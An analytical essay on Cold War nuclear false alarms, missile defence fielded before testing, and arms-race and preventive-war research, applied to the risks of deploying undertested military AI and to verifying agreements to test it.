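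2. The top leaders, probably including the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, had to issue a "preliminary command". Without it, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
3. The General Staff then had to wait for confirmation, which would normally be the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
4. The leaders had to order the launch. They might have chosen not to, for example if only one warhead had exploded.

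Soviet planners had decided to ride out an attack before retaliating, partly because their radars would have detected missiles too late for them to do much else. They could accept heavy losses. In one document, they assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, disagreed. He thought Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way. Podvig has somewhat better evidence, because two similar alarms had occurred earlier in the Soviet system and neither started the launch procedure. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, showing his equipment to a visiting party official, ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Every higher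 command centre received warning of a missile attack from China, and the army's command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 a radar system treated calibration data as a real American missile.

Those were calmer times, however, than September 1983, when the Soviet Union had just shot down a South Korean airliner and relations with Washington were very bad. The written record is also thin, as Podvig acknowledges, and he relies heavily on memoirs and interviews. His account is a good guide to what the procedures required, but it is less reliable on what frightened leaders would have done.

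Oko had been in full service for nine months, so the alarm fits the idea of a dangerous break-in period. But Petrov dismissed it partly because he knew the system was new. The same false alarm from an older, more trusted system might have been harder to dismiss.

### NORAD's half-finished computers

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are consistent with the break-in hypothesis, even though NORAD had been operating from Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado since 1966. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) traces the alarms to a computer upgrade that was still unfinished. The new system was due to reach initial operational capability in 1976, but the date had slipped to November 1981. GAO blamed fragmented management and an order to use standard military computers that were inadequate for the job. Fear of Soviet missiles explains why the United States wanted better warning computers,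 but not why it relied on these before they were ready.

On 9 November 1979, somebody at NORAD accidentally fed test data simulating a large Soviet attack into the live warning computers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical because tension with the Soviet Union was low and the radar sites reported no missiles. Afterwards, NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test centre.

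The Soviet alarms of 1978 and 1979 had much the same cause. Each time, a test or demonstration on a working system produced data that the system treated as real. State A could repeat the mistake if it ran its new warning software beside the old, as suggested earlier, and let the trial results reach the duty officers' screens.

The next alarms came from a computer chip that cost 47 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, as a way of checking that the lines worked. The chip began inserting the digit 2. On 28 May 1980 two command posts briefly saw thousands of missiles on their displays, and officers took no action. Using declassified documents, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the longer alarm that followed on 3 June:

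- **2.25 a.m.** A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles from submarines and then 200.
- **2.27** Strategic Air Command told its bomber crews to start their engines.
- **2.28** NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch.
- **2.31** The display showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **2.39** The Pentagon's command centre, whose own display now showed an attack, called a conference of duty officers.
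- **2.49** The Pentagon raised this to a higher-level conference, of a kind that could involve the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- **2.51** A flying command post took off in the Pacific.
- **2.57** The conference ended.

Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could see data directly from satellites and some of the radars, which showed no attack, and NORAD also told them there was none. The alert still lasted half an hour, largely because everyone was following a checklist. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

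NORAD added a software check and then tried to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that the new check had not immediately identified the error. Strategic Air Command sent its crews back to their bombers, although everybody already knew that the system was producing false messages.

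None of this came very close to war. Crews can easily shut down engines they have started, and nobody brought the president into a conference. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Brown's assurance to Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis even if there was another false alert. The chip failure does little to support the break-in hypothesis, because a chip can fail in an old computer as easily as in a new one. But NORAD's software also did too little to check outgoing messages, and thorough trials should expose that sort of weakness. The problem continued after the upgrade. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD had dealt with the known causes but that false events "have not stopped".

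### RYaN and the Able Archer scare

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began a programme called RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to spot American preparations for a surprise strike. Officers abroad watched for signs such as lights burning late in government buildings. A computer model used tens of thousands of military, political and economic factors to calculate Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The US president's intelligence advisory board wrote in 1990 that this score had fallen to 45 by 1984, and that the Soviets regarded 40 as a critical threshold. Nobody could have tested whether the score predicted war, because there had never been a nuclear surprise attack to compare it with.

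In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought it was cover for a real attack. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had already warned the American envoy Averell Harriman in June about a "red line" that the two countries might cross through miscalculation, according to notes published by the National Security Archive (2013). The advisory board thought Soviet fear of war was genuine. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* criticises the board for saying too little about what might have caused that fear, including American bombers that flew towards Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment. The historian Simon Miles, however, argued in 2020 that the war scare over Able Archer never happened.

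If there was a danger, American caution helped to contain it. Leonard Perroots, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed that Soviet forces had raised their readiness during the exercise and advised against raising the readiness of US forces too.

RYaN is weak evidence for a break-in period, because nobody has shown that its computer model misled a Soviet leader. It is still the nearest Cold War equivalent to an AI adviser that overstates hostility. Its information came from officers ordered to look for signs of an attack, and some reported signs without believing an attack was coming.

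### American missile defence: deploy first, test later

The best-documented case of early deployment is the American system for intercepting long-range missiles. A rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where it must pick out the enemy warhead and collide with it. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) reports that by August 2000 the system had missed two of its three attempts. The Pentagon's test office concluded that the results justified further development but not deployment, and made 50 recommendations for better testing. President Bill Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

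In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the military to begin fielding the system by 2004. GAO described the threat in 2005 as missiles from Northeast Asia, which in practice meant North Korea. The Pentagon chose September 2004 as its deadline. In February of that year, GAO listed what it would not know by then:

- None of the main components had flown in a test in the form in which troops would use it.
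- The Missile Defense Agency, which ran the programme, did not plan to demonstrate an important radar in Alaska, Cobra Dane, in a flight test before the deadline.
- It did not plan a flight test of the whole system either.
- It had not yet tried both of its new booster rockets in an attempted intercept.
- Flight tests planned up to September 2007 would not include certain decoys that the test office thought an enemy could easily make.

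The agency had started to upgrade a ground facility where it could test the kill vehicle realistically, but it postponed those tests to pay for other priorities. In April 2004, GAO's second *Missile Defense* report of that year found that production delays had made the interceptors late and pushed back the flight tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the report's conclusion that the system would be "largely unproven" when it went on alert.

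Supporters of the deployment had a reasonable case. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld promised only "a very preliminary, modest capability", and even a poor defence might have stopped a single North Korean missile. An interceptor in its silo cannot raise a false alarm, so an unreliable one is less dangerous than an unreliable warning satellite. GAO accepted that the new sites and radars would also make later tests more realistic, because until then every target had flown from California and every interceptor from one Pacific atoll. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* (2004) argued that the system had no demonstrated ability to defend anyone, and that realistic tests should come before deployment.

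In the Missile Defense Agency's first two intercept tests after deployment, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to leave the ground. In March 2006 GAO called the performance of some interceptors "questionable" because the programme had neglected quality control. That July, North Korea tested a long-range missile, which failed in less than a minute. Bush said afterwards that the United States had had a "reasonable chance" of shooting it down. The type of interceptor in the silos did not hit a target in a test until that September.

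Bush's remark suggests the main way this system could have done harm. If the North Korean crisis had worsened, he might have taken greater risks because he didn't know how little the tests had shown. North Korea never attacked, so nobody had to stop a disaster.

After its first interceptor had worked, the Missile Defense Agency fielded a redesigned kill vehicle that had not yet hit a target in a test. The new vehicle missed in both of its attempts in 2010. The older design missed in 2013, and the new one first succeeded in 2014. The system also hit its targets in 2017, 2019 and 2023. Since 1999 it has succeeded in a little over half of about 20 attempts, in tests that the agency planned in advance.

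### How well does the break-in hypothesis hold up?

In the V-22 crash described earlier, nothing caught the fault in time. Managers had only partly tested the dangerous airflow that forms when an aircraft descends too fast into the air its own rotors are pushing down. If one rotor loses lift before the other, the aircraft rolls over, and the crew have only seconds to react. The military studied the airflow thoroughly after the crash and first sent the V-22 to war in 2007. But fatal accidents continued. In June 2022 a clutch fault that engineers had known about for years killed five Marines, and in November 2023 a gearbox failure killed eight airmen off Japan.

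The other incident involved a Russian radar near Olenegorsk, at a site that had been on warning duty since 1970. In January 1995 the radar detected a research rocket from Norway and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar's operators probably never received the notice. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase, but Podvig doubts this and thinks it more likely that aides showed him the next day how the briefcase worked.

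| Incident | Time in service | How much did newness contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | A few days | A great deal, because nobody had tried the software on a moonrise |
| NORAD, 1979–80 | Upgrade unfinished | Partly, through weak software checks and testing on live computers |
| Oko, 1983 | Nine months | Probably a good deal, although trial operations had lasted four years |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | About 25 years at the site | Very little, because a message went astray |
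| V-22 crash, 2000 | Still in trials | A great deal, because the skipped tests covered this danger |
| Missile defence, 2004–13 | Three months to nine years | A great deal at first, and again after the redesign |

On the whole, these incidents support the hypothesis's claim that new systems fail more, but they are poor evidence for its claim that the danger then fades. NORAD's computers and the American kill vehicle suggest that the danger returns with each major upgrade. Military AI might never leave its break-in period. If a model's common faults take three months of use to appear, and the military replaces the model every month, crews will always be working with a model whose faults they do not yet know.

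Even the first half has limited support, since these cases are well known because something went wrong. A proper test would compare failure rates. For example, if half of all serious failures happened in a system's first two years, and those years made up a tenth of its working life, new systems would be failing at nine times the rate of old ones. Nobody has the figures to calculate this. Secrecy hides many incidents, especially Soviet ones, and systems that entered service early and worked well attract little attention.

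American records have gaps too. In 1979 and 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 1,500 to 2,000 lowest-level conferences a year about real launches and other physical events, fewer than 100 of which looked like a possible threat to North America. But until June 1980, nobody recorded when a computer or communications fault put false information on a screen, which happened perhaps two or three times a year.

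The absence of nuclear war is also less reassuring than it sounds. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia had at least eight notable false alarms between 1960 and 1995: the one at Thule, the Soviet ones of 1978 and 1979, the American ones of November 1979 and of 3 and 6 June 1980, the Oko alarm and the Norwegian rocket. If each had the same chance *p* of causing a war, all eight would have passed safely with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 5% when *p* is about 31%. The true risk was almost certainly far lower, but the reason to think so comes from what is known about the procedures, because the absence of war alone can't show whether the alarms were harmless or the two countries were lucky.

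### Which protections could AI weaken or strengthen?

In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, officers had separate evidence that contradicted the alarm. NORAD could ask its radar crews what they saw, Strategic Air Command had direct data from sensors, and Petrov had an image. An AI that merged all these sources into one assessment might hide the contradiction, so a warning display should keep the separate readings visible. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that officers in 1980 took a screen of random numbers seriously. If a sophisticated algorithm had produced the screen, a telephone call to NORAD might not have resolved the question, because NORAD might not have known how the algorithm reached its answer.

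Software could also make cross-checks much faster. In June 1980 one display showed 2,020 incoming missiles when no sensor had detected any. A program that compared every warning message with the sensor data behind it could have flagged the mismatch within a second. Such a program needs no machine learning, and NORAD introduced something similar after the alarms. AI could extend these checks to subtler mismatches, like the false missile tracks mentioned earlier.

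Officers' scepticism is harder to preserve. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that all but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. Suppose each centre's crew had a 1 in 30 chance of misjudging a false order. If the crews judged independently, one centre would obey on average. If every centre relied on the same AI model with the same error rate, usually none would obey, but one time in 30 all of them would.

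Crews may also become less sceptical as systems improve. Soviet officers doubted their warning equipment because it often broke down. Crews would trust an AI more if it had been right for ten years, and would be less likely to challenge its first serious mistake. Realistic drills with deliberate false alarms might help them stay alert, provided the drills ran on separate computers.

According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, the senators who investigated the American alarms worried that an enemy might feed stray data into the system to confuse its operators (Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). An officer who has learned to expect such an attack may doubt a genuine all-clear. AI gives officers more reason to worry, because an enemy can sometimes change a model's conclusion by altering its input in ways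 a person would not notice.

The strongest protection on the Soviet side was probably that generals had time to wait. Under Soviet policy, they expected to retaliate after an attack had landed, so they did not need to trust a satellite warning straight away. Russia may be moving away from that policy. Since 2020, its nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions that could allow it to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the government extended this to a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig does not know whether the actual procedures have changed, and thinks the wording may be meant to keep attackers guessing. He is sure that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

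Geist and Lohn hope that more reliable warnings from better AI would make leaders less likely to retaliate against an attack that never happened, but they warn that a state might also take more risks if it were confident that it could use AI to predict escalation.

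## Do arms races and fear of a first strike lead to war?

Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914 and then went to war, while the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear missiles against each other for decades without going to war. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about which case is typical. They have also asked how often governments attack because they fear being attacked, as states do in the more alarming accounts of undertested AI.

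### What counts as an arms race?

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, influentially defined an arms race as two or more states raising their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. The states must also be roughly comparable in strength and have closely linked foreign and defence policies. According to Scharre's summary in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5% annual growth, about seven years at 10%, and about three at 25%.

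By this definition, a state that replaces old radars with better ones, even to counter a particular rival, is in an arms race only if its spending also rises unusually fast. Other scholars use different thresholds, and some use none.

### Do arms races end in war?

Wallace examined 99 disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. For each dispute, he smoothed the growth rate of each side's military spending and multiplied the two rates, so the result was high only if both sides had been arming quickly. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. He concluded that arms races were at least an early warning that a dispute might escalate.

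Critics found serious problems with Wallace's result. Multiplying growth rates does not reliably exclude one-sided build-ups. If one state's spending grows by 30% a year and the other's by 5%, the product is 150, higher than the 144 when both grow by 12%. Wallace also counted each pair of enemies in the world wars separately, so two wars supplied most of his evidence. One of his cases was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, years into the Second World War.

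Diehl (1983) tried to replicate the finding in an article with the same main title, *Arms Races and Escalation*, using disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He counted an arms race only if both sides' spending had grown by an average of at least 8% a year over the previous three years. Most of the correlation disappeared. If arms races made no difference, a correlation as large as the one that remained would still turn up by chance about 30% of the time.

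Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by combining the critics' measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. In every combination, arms races had a positive and statistically significant link with war, and removing the contested world-war pairs changed little. The table includes her result for the measure Diehl had used.

| Researcher | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
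|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's figures are the most useful of the three because her dataset is larger and she checked whether her result depended on her choices of method. She found that disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely as other disputes to become wars, but roughly three-quarters of them still ended without war.

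In later work she found that military build-ups among nuclear-armed powers did not raise the risk of war in the way build-ups had before 1945. Such states have fought so few wars with each other that no statistical test of this finding can be very strong. The evidence on smaller states is newer. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, noted that virtually all the earlier work had looked at major powers, so it may not apply to states such as India and Pakistan.

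### Which way does the cause run?

If two states arm because they both expect a war, the arms race will come before the war without having caused it. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

Long-running rivalry is the obvious candidate for a common cause of arms races and war, and Rider, Findley and Diehl later argued for it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there are 100 disputes between long-running rivals and 200 between other states. Arms races precede 60 of the rivals' disputes and 20 of the others. War follows 30% of the rivals' disputes and 5% of the others, whether or not there was an arms race.

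- After an arms race there are 80 disputes and 18 + 1 = 19 wars, a rate of 24%.
- Without one there are 220 disputes and 12 + 9 = 21 wars, a rate of about 10%.

These rates are close to Sample's, although the arms races in the example have no effect whatever.

Rivalry alone does not seem to explain the link between arms build-ups and war, because the link also appears when rivals are compared only with other rivals. In a newer set of 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, 21% of those that followed a build-up by both sides became wars, compared with 8% of the rest. But the coding of the build-ups is provisional. Some rivals are also much more hostile than others, and the most hostile may still be the most likely both to arm and to fight.

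States do prepare for wars they see coming, but Sample (2016), in *Anticipating War?*, argues that their own earlier policies, including arms build-ups, help create the wars they anticipate. She found that states in territorial conflicts make final preparations for war only after their relations have deteriorated over time. Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, suggests a mechanism: leaders who think in terms of power politics see a dispute differently when both sides are arming, and choose policies that make war more likely.

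A much broader comparison, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), gives less support to the idea that arming provokes war. It covers 161 countries over 75 years and finds no rise in conflict in the first few years after a country increased its military spending, and a small fall later. A 12% increase, the average size of a yearly change, was associated with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. This is a drop of about half a percentage point, since the countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied. Countries that expect a war tend to spend more beforehand, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so the lack of a short-run rise is informative.

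But most of the conflicts in the data were civil wars, and an ordinary budget increase by one country is much milder than an arms race between two. The later effect also depended on the type of government. The same 12% increase was associated with a 3.6% fall in the likelihood of conflict for democracies and a rise of just under 1% for autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro also looked at pairs of states and found no significant effect on direct conflict between them.

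According to Nioutsikos, the debate over whether arms build-ups lead to war seems to have reached a stalemate. I think there is a modest probability that arms races add to the risk of war between states that are already hostile, and a low probability that an arms race alone would turn a manageable dispute into a war.

### Do states strike first because they are afraid?

Pre-emptive war seems to be very rare. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three cases in the previous hundred years: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He thought the reasons were largely political. A state that shoots first looks like the aggressor and may lose the support of other countries, which it often values more than the military advantage of surprise. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's government knew that Egypt and Syria were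 about to attack, but Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a pre-emptive air strike, largely because she feared losing American help.

Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, argues that leaders can rarely tell whether a rival is mobilising to attack or as a precaution, and that starting a war makes its harm certain while the enemy's attack is only probable. He thinks pre-emption makes sense only if a government has fully reliable intelligence that an attack is coming and can reduce the damage by striking first, conditions he calls "two big ifs".

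Betts approves of only one of Reiter's three cases, Israel's in 1967. Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Israel's narrow territory was vulnerable to an Arab offensive. Israel also depended on reservists and could not keep them from their jobs for long without wrecking its economy, so waiting became more expensive every week. China feared that American forces would move against it if they reached its border with Korea, but Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have.

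Three cases in a century may mean that the fear of a first strike is weak, or that governments avoid situations in which it would be strong. During the Cold War, both superpowers spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos so that neither would have to strike first. The number of cases is low partly because of those precautions, and it may rise if AI weakens them.

Fear of a nuclear first strike can also make leaders more careful about starting a conventional war. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, uses a new dataset on nuclear-armed states and argues that conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. This reverses part of the stability-instability paradox, an older idea that safe nuclear arsenals make smaller wars easier to start.

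Nuclear risk can rise, however, even when wars become less likely. Suppose two states with secure arsenals have a 10% chance of a conventional war in some period, and such a war has a 2% chance of turning nuclear. The risk of nuclear war is then 0.2%. If AI makes the arsenals vulnerable, the states might become more cautious, reducing the chance of a conventional war to 3%, while the chance of such a war turning nuclear rises to 20%. The risk of nuclear war would then be 0.6%, three times as high.

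### Did anybody want the war of 1914?

The First World War is the most important of the three cases for this argument because it is the usual example of a war nobody wanted. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, a month after the assassination of its crown prince. Russia, Serbia's protector, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium three days later, because its generals planned to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready. Their plan required troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising, so Germany could not mobilise without attacking.

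One school of historians and political scientists blames these plans. As Betts puts the argument, every great power relied on rapid mobilisation and attack, so once one began to mobilise, the rest had to follow or risk being caught unprepared. Stephen Van Evera traced the plans to a "cult of the offensive", a belief across Europe that the attacker had the advantage, which machine guns and trenches soon disproved. Jervis's view of 1914, described earlier, belongs to the same school.

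The historian Marc Trachtenberg disagrees, arguing that political leaders understood what mobilisation meant and kept control of the decision. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, and renewed it the next day when his foreign minister persuaded him that war was probably unavoidable. He was able to reverse the order, so railway timetables did not force his decision. On this view, the timetables affected when the war began more than whether it did.

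Germany's leaders feared Russia's future strength as well as an immediate attack. Russia was rebuilding its army under a programme due to finish around 1917, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, thought Germany's chances in a war would only get worse. To that extent 1914 was a preventive war rather than a pre-emptive one, and classifying it that way would reduce Reiter's count of pre-emptive wars to two.

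Trachtenberg better explains how the leaders behaved in the last days of July 1914, but his account is compatible with part of Van Evera's. A leader can knowingly accept a risk of war and still be wrong about what the war will be like. If the generals had expected four years of trenches, the leaders might have decided against risking war. A president who relies on undertested AI could make a similar mistake by deliberately acting early to exploit a speed advantage that the system doesn't have.

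If the belief that attackers had the advantage helped cause war in 1914, wars should also be more common when attackers really do have the advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), James Fearon's study of wars in Europe, found the support for this "decidedly mixed". Two facts fit the prediction: great powers have kept the peace since nuclear weapons made conquest so hard, and neighbours fight far more often than distant states. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about, including their shared border.

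### Can preventive war make sense without a mistake?

Unlike pre-emptive wars, preventive wars are not rare. Of the 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon's time, between 19% and 33% were pre-emptive or preventive, depending on how they are classified. Classifying them is hard because nearly every government that starts a war calls it defensive.

In theory, preventive war can happen without error or panic. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states fight at all, since war is costly and both sides should usually prefer a settlement. One reason they may fail to reach a settlement is a commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to honour today's bargain once it has the power to demand a better one.

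Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. B has a 60% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to B. Next year A will have a new AI system that cuts B's chance to 30%. Fighting would then be worth 20 to B and 60 to A. If they avoid war then and split the 20 they save equally, B gets 30.

A could promise B a share of 55 for good, and both would prefer that to war now. But next year A would have no reason to keep its word, so B compares 50 with 30 and attacks. In general, B attacks if

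(fall in its chance of winning) × (value of the stake) > (its cost of war)

In this example, the fall in B's chance is worth 30 and the war costs 10. If that chance fell by only 3 percentage points a year, B would never gain enough by fighting in any one year to justify the cost. Sudden shifts in power are therefore more dangerous than slow ones. Levy, who has written several studies of preventive war, stresses that in such cases the particular quarrel matters less than power itself.

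Nuclear weapons can deter an attack even when the attacker expects to win. If B would gain 100 by winning and A's retaliation would do 1,000 in damage to B, attacking would leave B worse off whatever its chances of winning. This may partly explain Sample's nuclear exception. Deterrence fails if B thinks it can destroy A's missiles first, or if B expects A's new system to destroy B's own deterrent later, because B's survival is then at stake.

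Nuclear history is fairly reassuring. Few changes in military power have been as large or as easy to foresee as the spread of the bomb. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 and knew it would end, but did not attack the Soviet Union to prolong it. Betts records that a navy secretary, a senator and a general, among others, promoted preventive war in the early 1950s, and that officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s. These proposals never got very far. Stalin died in 1953, and President Nixon's opening to China turned Mao into a tacit ally.

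Betts couldn't find a past preventive war that he would call a good example. Even Israel's 1981 air strike on the Osirak reactor in Iraq may have spurred the weapons programme it was meant to stop.

### Is there an AI arms race?

Scharre judged in 2021 that military AI spending was too small to pass Wallace's test. He relied on a Bloomberg Government estimate that American military research and development on AI came to $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget.

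However, a small budget can still grow at the pace of an arms race. Growth of 10% a year from $5 billion would produce about $8.9 billion by fiscal 2026, and growth of 25% about $19 billion. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. This figure is not directly comparable with the $5 billion, because much of it is for drones rather than software. If the two were comparable, the growth rate would be about 18% a year, and still above 10% after inflation. Despite the mismatch, American spending may well have passed Wallace's threshold for growth, while remaining little more than 1% of the defence budget.

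The rest of the test is harder to meet. An arms race requires at least two states to be building up their arms, and China publishes no comparable figure for military AI. Wallace measured total military spending. The White House asked for about 13% more for defence in fiscal 2026, while China announced an increase of 7.2% in its 2025 budget. Wallace meant sustained growth on both sides, which one large American request does not show, though China's official budget probably understates its spending. He also excluded growth with domestic causes, and much of the American haste described earlier is explained by budget deadlines, office politics and the war with Iran. The evidence for an AI arms race, by the traditional definition, is stronger than it was in 2021 but still incomplete.

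Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that "race" is the wrong word, because a race has a finish line, as the race to the Moon did, whereas military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities. Knowledge also leaks, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models on the answers.

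If leads in AI are this short, the motive for preventive war is weaker, since B can expect to catch up within months. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads have lasted for decades in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, which depend on factories and experience that are hard to copy. Military AI is probably somewhere in between. A rival can imitate a model, but not years of classified sonar recordings or a crew's practice with the system. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI would give the leader a permanent advantage. This is the least certain part of their argument, because AI already does a growing share of AI research.

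Talk of an AI arms race could become self-fulfilling, since each side treats the other's spending as proof that the race is real. A state that believed its rival was close to a weapon that could neutralise its defences might decide that a nuclear strike offered better odds than waiting. This could happen even if lasting leads are unlikely, because the state could overestimate its rival's lead.

### What is different about software?

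Before 1914, British officials could count the battleships in German dockyards, and a new one took years to build, so both sides could see a change in the naval balance coming. Targeting software, like warning software, can change overnight without a rival noticing. If B learns of the change only afterwards, it has no opportunity for preventive war. But B may also have to assume that such a change could come at any moment, which is more unnerving than a building programme with a known completion date.

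Much of the relevant spending is also outside defence budgets. Scharre notes that private firms account for most investment in AI, and that most of it has nothing to do with weapons. A rival can't easily tell a commercial boom from preparation for war, since the same model might be used for both. The researchers who compared arms races with wars relied on military budgets, so their method might miss a dangerous build-up in AI and wrongly treat a harmless one as dangerous.

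Scharre thinks biologists' idea of an arms race fits AI better. Predators and prey drive each other to become faster with no net gain for either, and armies could do the same by automating more decisions to keep up with their opponents. Such a race would cost little compared with building battleships, so it might never appear in Wallace's figures. It would resemble the mobilisation race of 1914, but the tsar had a night to change his mind, and leaders who had automated their decisions might not, which matters for Trachtenberg's argument.

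AI could also weaken the restraints that have kept pre-emption rare. Betts's two conditions for pre-emption were reliable intelligence of an attack and the ability to reduce its damage by striking first. With AI, states might meet both conditions more often, or wrongly believe they do if nobody has tested the AI properly. Reiter's political restraint depends on everyone seeing who started the war, but a cyberattack that quietly disables a rival's missiles might never be traced. Such an attack may also have to come early, because access to a network can disappear with the next software update, much as Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long in 1967.

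The commitment problem also affects the decision to test. If state A announces eighteen months of trials for a system that could threaten state B's deterrent, B learns roughly how long it has to act. A's generals could cite this as a reason to deploy early or to keep the trials secret. B would find either harder to accept than a warning system that A tested openly and without rushing.

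## Can states that distrust each other agree to test first?

State B could accept A's new warning system more easily if A had tested it openly, but B would need to be able to verify that the tests had happened. Earlier arms agreements dealt with objects that inspectors could count or measure. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

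Nobody has a comparable instrument for software. An inspector could watch A's program pass a trial, and A could then install a different one. Examining the code would be more informative, but B might learn how to fool A's sensors. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call this an arms control "dead zone" in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Civilian and military AI are often the same, so monitoring military AI would expose a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

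Human control is just as hard to check. A visitor to a command post could see that an officer holds a key, but not whether that officer ever disagrees with the computer.

### How good would inspection have to be?

Inspection can be useful without being perfect. In the assurance game described earlier, A should test only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to test too. Suppose inspectors would catch B deploying early with probability *d*, soon enough for A to deploy as well. A would then get 1, the payoff when both deploy, instead of 0. If *p* is the chance that B tests, testing is worth 3*p* + *d*(1 − *p*) to A, while deploying early is still worth 1 + *p*. Testing is better if

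*p* > (1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d*)

The last column repeats the calculation for the case of high enmity, where being left behind costs A 3.

| Chance of catching B in time | Trust A needs | Trust A needs when enmity is high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 17% | 44% |
| 95% | 5% | 17% |

Inspection can also restrain a state that would prefer to deploy alone. Suppose B gets 4 for deploying alone, 3 if both test and 1 if A catches it and deploys too. If the chance of getting caught is *d*, B's expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. B does better to test as agreed whenever *d* is above one-third.

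A would have difficulty catching B in time, because B could start relying on its software overnight. A could protect itself by keeping its own unfinished system ready to switch on, but B might take that as a sign that A was about to cheat.

### What could each side observe?

| Measure | What a rival could observe | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | The text, and whether published doctrine matches it | Keep an officer who approves whatever the software proposes |
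| Shared test standards | The standards, and any published scores | Train the software on the test, or deploy a version that never took it |
| Notice of exercises and incidents | Whether an exercise matches its notice | Hide real preparations behind an exercise, or report only minor incidents |
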